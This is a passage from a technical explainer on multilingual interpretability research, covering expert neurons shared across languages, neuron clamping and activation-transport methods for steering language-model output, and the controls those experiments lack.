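An average can also hide how few pairs of languages share expert neurons. Stańczak and colleagues tested whether each pair shared more neurons than random lists would, correcting for the number of tests. In multilingual BERT, 40 per cent of pairs had significant overlap for grammatical number, but only 15 per cent did for gender and 8 per cent for tense. Related languages and those with more training data tended to share more.

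Newer models show extensive sharing too, though most of the research concerns neurons that matter for processing a language rather than neurons for a concept. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, studied 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in six languages. They looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changed the model's output for every test sentence in a language. Of the neurons they found, those that met this criterion in all six languages were "shared", and the rest were "exclusive". Each type made up roughly 0.3 per cent of the network. Among models of similar size in the same series, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation to the next and correlated with scores on multilingual tests (0.92 on average).

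A neuron can be essential in all six languages without having anything to do with meaning, for example because it helps to end sentences. The title's "abstract thought" is therefore a stronger description than the evidence supports. The rise across model generations still suggests that findings from BLOOM, a 2022 model, may understate how much languages share neurons in newer models.

Pairs of languages can share experts without any expert being common to all the languages. Spanish might share 83 experts with Portuguese and a different 83 with Chinese. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities*, found many neurons that were often active in several of ten languages but not in all of them. These were most common in the first layers, while neurons active in all ten dominated the middle layers. For word senses, counting how many languages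 each neuron is an expert for would be more informative than another average over pairs.

Evidence is mixed on how many neurons related languages share. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that Swedish and Danish share 290 of their language neurons in Llama-3.1, about three-quarters of each language's total. But *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites an earlier finding that similar languages may share few neurons in models such as BLOOM. The overlap may depend on the model, or on whether the method selects neurons for being active in a language or for distinguishing it from others.

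Several studies agree that sharing peaks in the middle layers, but *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* reports that shared sparse autoencoder features dominate the early layers of Gemma2-2b, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found features for grammatical concepts that many languages share in two eight-billion-parameter models. Removing only the multilingual features reduced a grammar classifier to near chance across languages, so the classifier depended on them. However, an autoencoder feature can combine many neurons, so two languages could share a feature without sharing the same top neurons.

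### Does limited capacity force languages to share?

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute their results to compression. In their account, the model runs short of capacity as training continues and merges its separate versions of a concept into one. They draw on a theory that neural networks first fit their training data and then discard unnecessary details.

The timing fits, since overlap rises during training while the language becomes harder to identify from the middle layers. The researchers also propose mutual information as a measure of compression, because shared information is redundant. But high mutual information between two lists of scores doesn't show that the model has saved any space. The researchers set the list length at 500, and two such lists with 83 neurons in common contain 917 different neurons, only 8 per cent fewer than two lists with none in common.

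#### Did separate versions come first?

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model with 1.8 billion parameters. At first, most features responded to a meaningless mixture of text in both languages. By step 10,000, more of them responded to a single language, and often to a single word, such as "known" in English or "設備" (equipment) in Japanese. By the end, features that responded to both languages had become more common again, but now they had recognisable meanings, such as the definition of a term.

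Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, reached a different conclusion after studying 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. They asked the model to translate a word into French, such as the Estonian word for "skirt". During the translation, they replaced the model's internal vectors at that word with the average of vectors from prompts that translate another concept between other languages, such as "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", the averaged vectors must carry the concept in a form the model can also use when writing French.

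This usually worked about as well as asking for the translation of "mill" directly, even at early checkpoints. Vectors from English alone had an early advantage when the output was English, but not when it was Chinese or Russian. Körner and colleagues concluded that language-specific concept spaces do not form much earlier than shared ones. Averaging could also change which sense of a word the model chose. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the model sometimes switched from "avocado" to "attorney" when given the average, presumably because the other languages don't use one word for both.

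The disagreement may be only about what counts as early. EuroLLM was trained on four trillion tokens, so if its 26 checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are about 150 billion tokens apart. BLOOM-560M was trained on about 341 billion tokens, and its alignment had levelled off by step 100,000, after roughly 50 to 60 billion. The Japanese-English model had processed about 17 billion at step 10,000, if it went through its training text once. A phase of separate representations could therefore have ended before the first EuroLLM checkpoint.

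BLOOM's early overlap may also be low because, at step 1,000, the model did not yet have reliable experts for most concepts in any language. Two unreliable rankings will disagree even if the languages don't have separate representations. Comparing expert rankings from two halves of the Spanish sentences at each checkpoint would settle this. Separate representations require high agreement between the two halves and low agreement between Spanish and Chinese. At step 10,000, clamping the Spanish experts produced Spanish text about the right concept, which suggests that the model had at least some usable Spanish experts by then.

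#### Is capacity the cause?

Even if separate versions did come first, the model may have merged them for reasons other than lack of room. The Japanese-English features suggest that a model may learn words before meanings, and words mostly belong to one language. Once the model has learned that earthquakes cause damage, using that knowledge in every language improves its predictions, even if it has neurons to spare. Training text also contains translations, borrowed words and names that link languages directly. Sharing should therefore increase during training whether the model merges the versions to save room or because shared knowledge improves its predictions.

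The capacity explanation differs from the others in what it predicts about model size. If languages share neurons because a model lacks room, a larger model trained on the same text should share less. Stańczak and colleagues found that the base version of XLM-R, a multilingual model from Meta, generally shared more than the large version, and suggested compression as the reason. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest of three BLOOM models, all trained on the same text, had the highest overlap for most of training.

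Both comparisons used lists of 50 dimensions whatever the size of the model, so the expected overlap by chance was higher in smaller models. It was 4.9 per cent in the smallest BLOOM model and 2.4 per cent in the largest. Some of the apparent effect of size must come from this. In XLM-R, the proportion of language pairs with *significant* overlap was actually higher in the large version for two categories, at 74 per cent compared with 51 for number, and 70 per cent compared with 27 for part of speech.

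Wang and colleagues also found that overlap in BLOOM-560M collapsed at step 600,000. This collapse is better ignored than counted against the theory that limited capacity steadily pushes languages together. The model's English got worse at the same point, and Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two checkpoints that appeared corrupted, probably including this one.

Other evidence counts against lack of room as the main cause of sharing. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. If lack of room were the main cause, the larger model should have shared less, unless it also trained on much more text. The amount of training text also makes it hard to explain the rise in shared neurons across generations of Llama and Qwen. The models stayed about the same size, which seems to count against this explanation,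 but more training text would also leave less room for each fact.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the training text and kept the model the same. They trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text, and another on four languages without English. For each learned feature they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the languages, using the entropy

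H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

where pₗ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language l. Features were most multilingual in the middle layers in every case, so sharing does not require a dominant language to serve as a common code. In a smaller, four-layer model the rise and fall was absent, and all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property. Their results do show that depth affects where sharing occurs, but the models with different mixtures were all the same size, so they can't show whether a shortage of neurons causes it.

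The most direct test would be to train models of several widths on the same text and compare how much expert neurons overlap between languages, using lists that are the same fraction of each network and correcting for unreliable rankings. BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1 come close to such a pair, but Riemenschneider and Frank discuss whether the two models' trends match, not whether the larger model has less overlap. A complementary test would add languages while keeping the width and the amount of text per language fixed. If limited capacity causes the sharing, Spanish and Chinese should share more neurons as other languages are added. If they share just as many when the model is trained on those two languages alone, the sharing must have some other cause.

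## Clamping expert neurons to steer what a model writes

A neuron can predict a concept, and do so in several languages, without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Suau and colleagues held each of the k highest-ranked neurons for a concept at a fixed value while GPT-2 generated text. If the neurons influence the output, the text should turn towards the concept even when the prompt is unrelated to it.

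### The do(c, k) intervention

The fixed value comes from the positive sentences. For each expert neuron m, the researcher averages its highest activation in each of the N⁺ positive sentences:

γₘ = (1/N⁺) Σ zₘ,ᵢ

Here zₘ,ᵢ is the neuron's maximum in positive sentence i. The neuron in the six-sentence example had maxima of 4.1, 3.6 and 2.2 on the sentences about lead the metal, so its γ is 3.3. The intervention then overwrites the neuron's output at every token, whatever the text:

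do(c, k): zₘ := γₘ for every neuron m in Qₖ

where Qₖ is the set of k neurons with the highest average precision for concept c. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, where it marks a variable that someone has set rather than merely observed. The model's weights stay the same.

γ is the neuron's typical peak when the concept is present, although the group describes it as the typical value. If a neuron is normally active on only one token in twenty, clamping holds it at its peak on all twenty. Clamping hardly changes a neuron that already stays near its peak throughout a passage on metallurgy. It therefore affects neurons that respond briefly to a word much more strongly than those that follow a topic.

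In 2020, Suau and colleagues used the median of a neuron's maxima in the positive sentences instead of the mean. If the maxima in five sentences are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 11, the 11 raises the mean to 4, but the median is 2. The median is also less sensitive to wrong labels. If a tenth of the positive sentences use the wrong sense and the neuron is near zero on them, the mean falls by a tenth while the median barely changes. The median is therefore safer for OneSeC sentences, although neither paper compares the two.

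#### Clamping with a forward hook

A forward hook is a function that PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, calls whenever a layer finishes its calculation. The hook receives the layer's output and can change it before the next layer reads it. The essential part takes four lines:

```
def hook(module, inputs, output):
    output[..., units] = values
    return output
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
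```

`units` lists the expert neurons in that layer, and `values` lists their γ. Each layer with experts needs its own hook. Calling `handle.remove()` restores normal behaviour.

The dots in the second line are needed because a transformer layer outputs one vector per token, and the neurons are on the last dimension. The example code in the 2022 paper's appendix writes to `output[i][units]`, which works for a layer that outputs one vector per example. On a transformer layer, the same line would select tokens instead of neurons.

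The hook must also set the value at the point where the researcher measured it. The Apple group measures activations before the nonlinear function σ, so someone who records them after σ and clamps before it will set the wrong values. A hook also runs while the model processes the prompt, so it changes activations at the prompt's tokens unless the code excludes them. If the hook is left in place by mistake, it will also steer the text meant to serve as the unsteered baseline.

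### The product-of-experts argument

The group's explanation of why clamping should work starts from a formula:

p(x | y = c) ∝ p(y = c | x) p(x)

Here x is a text, and y = c means that it contains concept c. The model ordinarily writes x with probability p(x), and p(y = c | x) is the probability that x contains the concept. Multiplying the two for each text and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives the probability of each text given that the concept is present.

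Suppose a model has only three ways to continue "Once upon a time". It writes about an old man 90 per cent of the time, writes about a sparrow just under 10 per cent of the time, and repeats the word "bird" once in 10,000 times. A classifier gives these texts probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 1 of containing the concept of a bird. If we multiply each text's two probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1, the sparrow story has a probability of 91 per cent, the old man 9 per cent and the repetition 0.1 per cent. The classifier's probability makes text about birds more likely, while p(x), the model's own probability for the text, keeps it readable. If the classifier's probability were raised to the power of 100 before multiplying, the repetition would have a probability of 97 per cent.

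The formula is Bayes' theorem and holds for any language model and any classifier. It does not imply any part of the hypothesis, which is that the classifier already exists inside the language model, that it consists of the expert neurons, and that the model uses it when writing.

Clamping does not follow from the formula either. Suau and his co-authors describe a larger k as maximising p(y = c | x), but in the formula that probability is fixed for each text, regardless of how many neurons are clamped. They also expect p(x) to change little because k is tiny compared with the number of neurons in the model, but holding a few dozen neurons at their peaks on every token could still change the text a great deal. A direct test would generate thousands of unsteered continuations, weight them with a separate classifier according to the formula, and check whether clamped text has the same distribution.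 Without such a test, the formula helps illustrate the trade-off between concept and fluency but does not explain how clamping works.

### Birds, lead and unicorns

The best-known demonstration uses the concept bird%1:05:00 in GPT-2 Large, with the prompt "Once upon a time". Without clamping, the model wrote about a friend who taught high school English. With 40 neurons clamped, it wrote about treasures and a horse; with 60, it mentioned house sparrows; and with 80, it described ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings". With 200 clamped, or 0.048 per cent of the units, the model ended up just repeating the word "bird".

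The sequence has only one sentence for each number of neurons, so the apparent increase could be due to chance. Sampling is random, and another run with 40 neurons might have produced a bird while another with 60 might not. It is also unclear how the sentences were generated, because they appear in both papers and the papers describe different methods. The 2020 paper describes clamping at the median and sampling from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, while the 2022 paper describes clamping at the mean and sampling from the ten most likely tokens.

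Clamping the expert neurons for "lead" in a race made the model mention a podium, and clamping those for the metal made it mention nickel, zinc and copper. Neither continuation contains the word "lead", so the neurons did more than promote the word itself. But neurons for the general topics of racing and metallurgy would have had the same effect. Suau and colleagues took the negative sentences in the 2022 experiments from other words, so the experts for the metal did not have to distinguish it from a lead in a race.

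The group also used a prompt about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI had made famous. With 60 neurons clamped for "elevator", the model wrote that the scientists experienced "unusual levitation and deceleration", but no elevator appeared in the text. With 20 clamped for "football", it wrote that the unicorns became expert players and eventually had their own league. The researchers say they picked the football text as one of the best. These examples show that clamping can add a concept while keeping the prompt's story, but they don't show how often this happens.

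They also reported a failure with the concept work%1:06:00. By k = 70 the text had broken into fragments, including a marker that ends one document and starts another, and by k = 100 it was mostly the word "work". The best neuron for this concept had an average precision of only 0.85, compared with more than 0.998 for the concepts that worked with the unicorn prompt. The group took this as a sign that steering needs good experts, which is plausible but rests on one failed concept. Also, at k = 40 the model wrote about a palace, an architect and a museum, which is fairly close to this sense of "work", since WordNet files it under man-made objects.

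### Balancing "he" and "she"

The largest test in the 2022 paper measured which pronouns the model wrote. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 templates, such as "The nurse said that" and "The warrior desired that", to make 1,037 prompts. They clamped the experts for "woman" or "man" in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, and generated 100 continuations of each prompt at each setting. They looked for the parity point, where the model was as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his".

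They compared clamping with two other ways to steer the same model. FUDGE adjusts the probability of each next token using a small trained network that predicts whether a chosen word will appear later. PPLM-BoW repeatedly adjusts the model's internal vectors to make the words on a list more likely. They gave each method a one-word list, either "woman" or "man".

| Method | Median perplexity at parity, "woman" | Median perplexity at parity, "man" | Correlation with prior bias, "woman" | Correlation with prior bias, "man" |
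|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | 69.5 | 64.6 | −0.81 | 0.65 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 | −0.76 | −0.10 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 | not given | not given |

Clamping reached parity for every prompt, with a median of 15.3 neurons for "woman" and 3.9 for "man". The fractions presumably come from interpolating between settings. Its text was the most fluent, as measured by the original GPT model's perplexity on it. At parity, the clamped model wrote "woman" or "man" about as often as without steering, while FUDGE's text included the word more than 90 per cent of the time.

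This is much better evidence than the bird sentences because it covers many prompts and measures the effect through pronouns rather than the word that defines the concept. The comparison with the other methods is uneven, since clamping drew on hundreds of example sentences, while FUDGE and PPLM-BoW had a single word and their default settings. Suau and his co-authors acknowledge that longer word lists might have improved both.

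The correlations compare the number of neurons needed for parity with the model's original preference for "she" over "he", averaged for each occupation. The signs differ because when the model initially favours "he", reaching parity takes more neurons for "woman" and fewer for "man". When clamping for "man", 16 prompts needed more than 20 neurons, and 15 of them were about nurses. When clamping for "woman", 38 prompts did, including ones about warriors, priests and footballers. We should expect this pattern if each extra neuron shifts the pronouns by a similar amount, so it supports the idea that raising k gradually strengthens the steering. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's bias comes from these neurons.

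Individual parity points are imprecise. If 60 per cent of continuations contain one of the pronouns, the difference between "she" and "he" has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 100 continuations. A prompt that starts near balance can therefore reach parity by chance. Parity can also occur when the text breaks down. With PPLM-BoW, the difference fell to zero partly because the text had collapsed and the model rarely wrote either pronoun. Reporting both probabilities, not only their difference, makes such a collapse visible.

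### Do the highest-ranked neurons work best?

GPT-2 Large has about 10¹³⁶ possible sets of 30 neurons, too many to try them all. Ranking neurons by average precision is a shortcut, which Suau and colleagues checked by clamping neurons from further down the ranking. They clamped groups of 30 for "man" with the prompt "The nurse said that", and for "woman" with "The doctor said that". As controls, they clamped ten random sets of 30 and ran the model without clamping.

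In both cases, clamping the top 30 neurons produced the intended pronoun most often, and the effect generally weakened for lower-ranked groups. This shows that the effect depends on which 30 neurons are clamped. But the effect rose again for the neurons ranked 121 to 150 in the nurse test and for those ranked 91 to 120 in the doctor test. The researchers suggested that the top 30 may be missing some good experts, or that neurons should be chosen for how they work together.

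Average precision measures what activates a neuron, but not how the neuron affects the text. A neuron can detect women almost perfectly and contribute little to the choice of pronoun, while one that ranks 100th may contribute a lot. Average precision also does not account for how far γ is from the neuron's ordinary value, and so how strong the intervention is. It is a good way to narrow hundreds of thousands of neurons to a few hundred candidates, but not to rank them by influence.

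To get the strongest steering, a researcher could clamp the candidates in groups, keep the groups with the largest effect, and confirm the result on new prompts. The new prompts are necessary because the best of many groups, like the best of many neurons, will look better than it is. The published control also needs repeating with word senses, because it covers only two prompts and two concepts, both about gender. English marks gender in its pronouns far more directly than it marks the difference between a metal and a race.

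### Choosing k and scoring the text

No single value of k works for every concept and model. The bird example collapsed somewhere between 80 and 200 neurons and "work" by 70, while pronouns often needed fewer than 16. In *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), which ranks neurons by AUROC instead of average precision and aims to reduce toxic language, the best number of neurons also varied from model to model. Another option is to use every neuron above a threshold of average precision, as Fedzechkina and colleagues did when comparing concepts. This gives more neurons to concepts with many good detectors, but the threshold still has to be chosen, and the low threshold that best matched human judgements would probably select far too many neurons to clamp.

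The practical solution is to try values that roughly double, such as 0, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200, on several prompts unrelated to the concept. Finding the experts took about 37 seconds per concept for GPT-2 on one graphics card, so most of the effort goes into generating and scoring text. If a concept appears in half of the 200 continuations generated at a setting, the standard error of that rate is about 3.5 percentage points.

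A second language model can judge whether the concept is present. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) gave the judge one sentence at a time with the concept's WordNet definition, and told it that the sentence might refer to the concept without using the word. This works well for word senses, because counting the word "lead" would miss a passage about metal pipes that never uses the word and include one about who has the lead in a race. It also helps to ask the judge about the other sense, because if clamping for the metal also produces more passages about races, the neurons probably respond to the spelling.

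Fluency needs its own score. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), two language models rated steered text separately for the presence of a shared theme and for grammatical fluency, and one score tended to fall as the other rose. A single score for "good text about lead" would hide that trade-off. Perplexity under a different model takes less compute, but it can improve when the text repeats one word over and over, because such text is easy to predict. The share of distinct words detects this repetition. Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the generated texts are to one another, shows when a model writes nearly the same story every time.

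The following results are invented, but they show what to look for when clamping neurons for the metal.

| k | Judged to be about the metal | Perplexity under another model | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 12 | 72% |
| 25 | 18% | 13 | 71% |
| 50 | 46% | 15 | 69% |
| 100 | 71% | 22 | 60% |
| 200 | 74% | 9 | 14% |

With 200 neurons, the model just repeats "lead", although 200 would seem the best choice from the concept score and perplexity alone. The sensible choice is 50 or 100, depending on how much loss of fluency is acceptable. That limit is best set before looking at the results, as Rodríguez and colleagues did when they accepted an increase of at most 1 in the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. The final figures should come from prompts not used to choose k.

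Steering can also fail in less obvious ways. The text can stay fluent but drift to a related topic, such as mining in general. It can also depart from the prompt, so that a story about unicorns becomes an encyclopedia entry on metals. Reading twenty continuations at each setting will reveal both problems. Clamping a few random sets of k neurons in the same way will show how much of any change comes from disturbing the model, rather than from the choice of neurons.

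### From clamping to activation transport

By 2024 the Apple group had largely moved away from constant clamps. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues conjectured that beyond a certain k a fixed value disrupts the model's computation, because it blocks whatever the neuron would otherwise have passed on about the context. Their replacement for the clamp scales each neuron's activation down in proportion to its AUROC, which removes the need to choose k but can only weaken a concept. (They had already noted in 2022 that setting experts to zero does not remove one.)

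For adding a concept, the successor is activation transport. Rodríguez and colleagues observe that most steering methods change an activation a in the same basic way:

T(a) = ωa + β

A clamp has ω = 0, so the output is always β and the original activation disappears. Adding a constant has ω = 1. Their own method, Linear-AcT, estimates both numbers from two sets of sentences, one generic and one containing the concept. It sorts the neuron's activations in each set, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and finds the straight line that best fits the pairs:

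ω = Σ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ², β = m_b − ωm_a

Here m_a and m_b are the average activations in the generic and concept sentences, and ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ are the sorted activations minus those averages. If a neuron has activations of −1, 0 and 1 in generic sentences and 2.5, 3 and 3.5 in sentences about the metal, then ω = 0.5 and β = 3.

| Original activation | Clamp at 3 | Add 3 | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
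| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Only Linear-AcT reproduces the values that the neuron has in real sentences about the metal. Adding a constant overshoots at both ends, and the clamp removes all variation. Later layers were trained on activations that vary with the text, so holding dozens of neurons at their peaks may create a combination that never occurred in training.

Linear-AcT also averages each neuron's activations over the tokens of a sentence instead of taking the maximum. In a test on Gemma2-2B, maps built from maxima cut toxic output from 4.2 to 1.8 per cent but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.1 to 47.0. Maps built from averages cut toxic output to 0.7 per cent and lowered the MMLU score only to 51.9. This supports the suspicion that a neuron's maximum activation is a poor guide to how active it should be at every token, although the test did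 not use clamping.

The strength of the intervention no longer depends on the number of neurons. A setting λ moves each activation part of the way:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the activations match those in the concept sentences as closely as a straight line allows. With clamping, increasing the number of neurons from 40 to 60 adds 20 new neurons at full strength, so it changes which neurons are steered as well as how strong the steering is.

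Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on seven OneSeC concepts, including football, cloud and flower, using 700 sentences for each concept and 700 from other concepts. They generated 500 continuations of "Once upon a time" at each strength. The concept appeared most often at λ ≈ 1, where the judge found it in a median of 87 per cent of sentences. At higher strengths, the concept appeared less often and the text became less fluent. ITI-C, which adds a constant derived from a trained classifier, did about as well, but at a strength of 5. Its best strength for toxicity was different.

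One failure is specific to word senses. When the researchers steered towards clouds in the sky, ITI-C at a strength of 5 instead produced a text about "cloud-based computing infrastructure", while Linear-AcT at full strength wrote about high-level clouds over Bermuda. These are single examples, but they show why the judge needs the definition as well as the word.

The experiment doesn't show that transport adds concepts better than a clamp, because the researchers left the 2022 method out of this comparison. Linear-AcT also changes every neuron in the layers it acts on, so its success is little evidence of whether a few dozen expert neurons carry a concept. That hardly matters to someone who wants text about lead, but the clamp, though crude, is still the more informative experiment for testing expert neurons.

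Linear-AcT estimates its maps one layer at a time. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, trained the maps for all layers together and used the same training to select which neurons to change. The joint maps were slightly worse at producing a single concept, which appeared in 73 per cent of sentences, compared with 82 per cent for Linear-AcT. They were much better at combining two concepts, such as an elephant and football, with both appearing in 19 per cent of sentences, compared with about 1 per cent for Linear-AcT. Asking Gemma2-2B to include both worked 17 per cent of the time. Current models follow such requests far more reliably, so the main use of steering for an ordinary concept is to learn about the model.

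All these methods still act on every token, whether or not it needs changing. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, added a gate h between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the change each token receives:

(1 − h)t + hT(t)

where t is the token's vector at that layer. The gate is a simple classifier, trained to separate sentences that need steering from those that should stay as they are. In their illustration, ordinary steering towards "pear" puts pears into any text, while the gated version does so only when the text is about fruit. They trained the gate on sentence averages because nobody had labelled individual tokens, so its decisions about single words are extrapolations. In a preliminary experiment with a simpler rule, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports similar control at much lower perplexity from changing activations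 only when they are already in the range typical of the target concept.

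## Clamping neurons found in one language and seeing which language comes out

Riemenschneider and Frank clamped experts found in one language and recorded which language the model wrote, to see whether those experts also influence text in other languages. If experts found using Spanish sentences represent the concept of an earthquake rather than Spanish words about earthquakes, clamping them should produce text about earthquakes, but not necessarily in Spanish.

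### The BLOOM experiment

For each of their 200 concepts, they took the top 500 experts from the Spanish sentences and fixed each at its median value in the Spanish sentences that contain the concept. They gave BLOOM-560M only a start token, so the prompt favoured no language or subject. They generated 100 texts of up to 64 tokens per concept, or 20,000 per checkpoint, and used the program LangDetect to identify the language of each text.

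| Training step | Output with neurons from Spanish sentences |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | mostly punctuation, which LangDetect cannot classify |
| 10,000 | mainly Spanish, with a good deal of English, some Portuguese and some Chinese |
| 100,000 | mainly English, then Chinese and Spanish |
| 200,000 | French becomes more common |
| 300,000 | Chinese, English and French dominate |
| 400,000 | mostly English, with much less Spanish |

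Clamping neurons found in Chinese sentences gave the same trend, with the output moving from Chinese towards English. Clamping neurons found in Swahili sentences did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

Riemenschneider and Frank conclude that the model first has separate neurons for a concept in each language and later has neurons that encode the concept's meaning independently of language. They support the second claim with sample texts, which this section summarises in English.

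| Concept | Neurons from | Step 10,000 | Step 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| earthquake | Spanish | Spanish: something felt at "maximum intensity" for 40 minutes, and several volcanoes | English: strong earthquakes in Japan on Saturday |
| earthquake | Chinese | Chinese: over 30 safety hazards, inspected by geological disaster staff | English: no obvious risk to the city, and records "at 8.4 degrees" |
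| joy | Spanish | Spanish: someone loves a new challenge | English: "Simple joy to everybody" |
| joy | Chinese | Chinese: the same sentence about lifelong happiness, repeated | English: praise for someone's photographs |

At step 400,000, both texts from Spanish neurons mention the concept, but neither text from Chinese neurons does. A reader who did not know which neurons were clamped might not guess "earthquake" from the text about the city, or "joy" from the praise for the photographs. Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages of all the texts but did not score their subjects, so the only evidence that the English output is about the right concept is a few examples.

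### Is English simply the default?

The other difficulty is that BLOOM may write in English by default. The paper's text reports no run without clamping, but *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024), the source of its sampling settings, reports 100 unclamped texts that BLOOM-560M generated from the same start token. Half were in English, 13 per cent in French, 9 per cent in Spanish and none in Chinese.

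English makes up 30 per cent of BLOOM's training text, so it is overrepresented in the unclamped output. Some of the excess may come from program code, which often contains English comments. A larger BLOOM model produced code several times in the same setting. A large share of English at step 400,000 is roughly what we should expect if clamping had no effect on the output language.

The comparison is only approximate because Kojima and colleagues used the finished model instead of the checkpoint from step 400,000, and a different language classifier, FastText. Chinese was the second most common language at step 100,000 and one of three that dominated at step 300,000, but it did not appear in any of the 100 unclamped texts, which suggests a true rate below about 3 per cent. The earlier checkpoints may have produced more Chinese by default, clamping may have made Chinese more likely, or the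 two classifiers may label some texts differently.

At step 10,000, Spanish neurons led mainly to Spanish text and Chinese neurons led mainly to Chinese. A default language cannot explain this, though, because a model has only one default at a given checkpoint. The choice of neurons, or the values at which they were fixed, must have affected the language. By step 400,000, this effect had weakened for both sets. The experiment is fairly good evidence that concept experts become less tied to their source language during training. It is much weaker evidence that they still carry the concept once that tie is gone, because neurons with no effect on the text would also have no effect on its language.

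Mostly English output is not evidence against shared meaning either. Suppose clamping the neurons raises the share of texts about earthquakes from 1 to 40 per cent in every language and doesn't change the mix of languages. If half the output is in English and 9 per cent in Spanish, English texts about earthquakes would make up 20 per cent of the total and Spanish ones less than 4 per cent. The neurons would work equally well in both languages, but a typical sample would contain more than five times as many earthquake texts in English as in Spanish.

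#### Why Spanish neurons produced Spanish

The early Spanish experts probably included detectors of particular Spanish words, such as "terremoto", which make those words more likely when clamped. Once the model has written one Spanish word, it is likely to continue in Spanish. The method should exclude neurons that are active for all Spanish text, because the negative sentences were also in Spanish and such neurons would score no better than chance.

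The values at which the neurons are clamped are another possible cause. A neuron that English and Spanish share may typically have a higher value in Spanish, so clamping it at its Spanish median could make Spanish output more likely. To separate these explanations, a researcher could clamp the Spanish experts at their medians in English earthquake sentences, and the English experts at their medians in Spanish ones. If the output language matches the language the medians came from rather than the one the neurons were found in, that would suggest the values are the cause.

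### The missing controls

Generating text without clamping at every checkpoint would show which language the model uses by default as training progresses. This would take almost no extra work, since it uses the same code with the hook removed. The same 20,000 texts would also show how often each concept appears by chance.

The experiment also needs a run that clamps 500 random neurons with the same distribution over layers as the experts, each fixed at its own median in the Spanish earthquake sentences. If this run also yields mostly English, then English output is not evidence that the experts encode meaning. Experts for a different concept, such as "joy", are a stricter control because they show whether clamping produces text about the chosen concept or just text of a certain kind.

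Scoring the concept separately in each language matters most, because an average over all languages would hide that a method works only in English. A second language model could judge every text against the WordNet definition without being told which neurons were clamped. For English, Spanish and Chinese, the result to report is the share of texts in that language that are about earthquakes with clamping, minus the share without it.

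The last control is to set the language with a prompt, such as "Once upon a time" in Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. Generating from the start token alone shows which language the model writes when free to choose, but it leaves some languages almost unrepresented. If clamping neurons found with Spanish sentences increases mentions of earthquakes after a Swahili opening, and the text stays in Swahili, then English cannot be responsible for the increase. Riemenschneider and Frank leave open whether a model can reliably use shared neurons when writing in a particular language, especially one with little training data.

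Clamping only some of the 500 neurons would also help show which ones produce the English text. On average, a Spanish list shares about a sixth of its neurons, or about 83, with the English list for the same concept. If clamping the shared neurons produces English text about earthquakes as well as clamping all 500 does, and clamping the other 417 does not, then the shared neurons are responsible. If the unshared neurons work just as well as the full set, overlap between expert lists is a poor guide to what the neurons do.

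### Why Swahili never appears

Neurons found from Spanish sentences produced Spanish at step 10,000, but neurons found from Swahili sentences did not produce Swahili at any checkpoint. This does not fit the account in which every language first has its own neurons for a concept and later merges them with those of other languages. BLOOM may never have developed separate Swahili experts strong enough to affect the output language, or it may have been barely able to write Swahili. Poor machine translation may also have left few good Swahili sentences from which to find experts. Prompting BLOOM in Swahili without clamping would show whether it can write the language.

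Riemenschneider and Frank describe a bias towards languages with plenty of training text. They also describe spillover between related languages, since clamping neurons found in Spanish produced some Portuguese. Because of the bias, someone who wants text about a concept in Swahili cannot expect to get it from neurons found in Swahili sentences, however well those neurons detect the concept. They have to set the language with the prompt or a second set of neurons.

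### Neurons for a language

Kojima and colleagues found that second kind by changing what counts as a positive sentence. For Spanish, they used 500 Spanish texts as positives and 2,500 texts in English, German, French, Chinese and Japanese as negatives. They averaged each neuron's activation over a text instead of using its maximum, because a language is present in every token.

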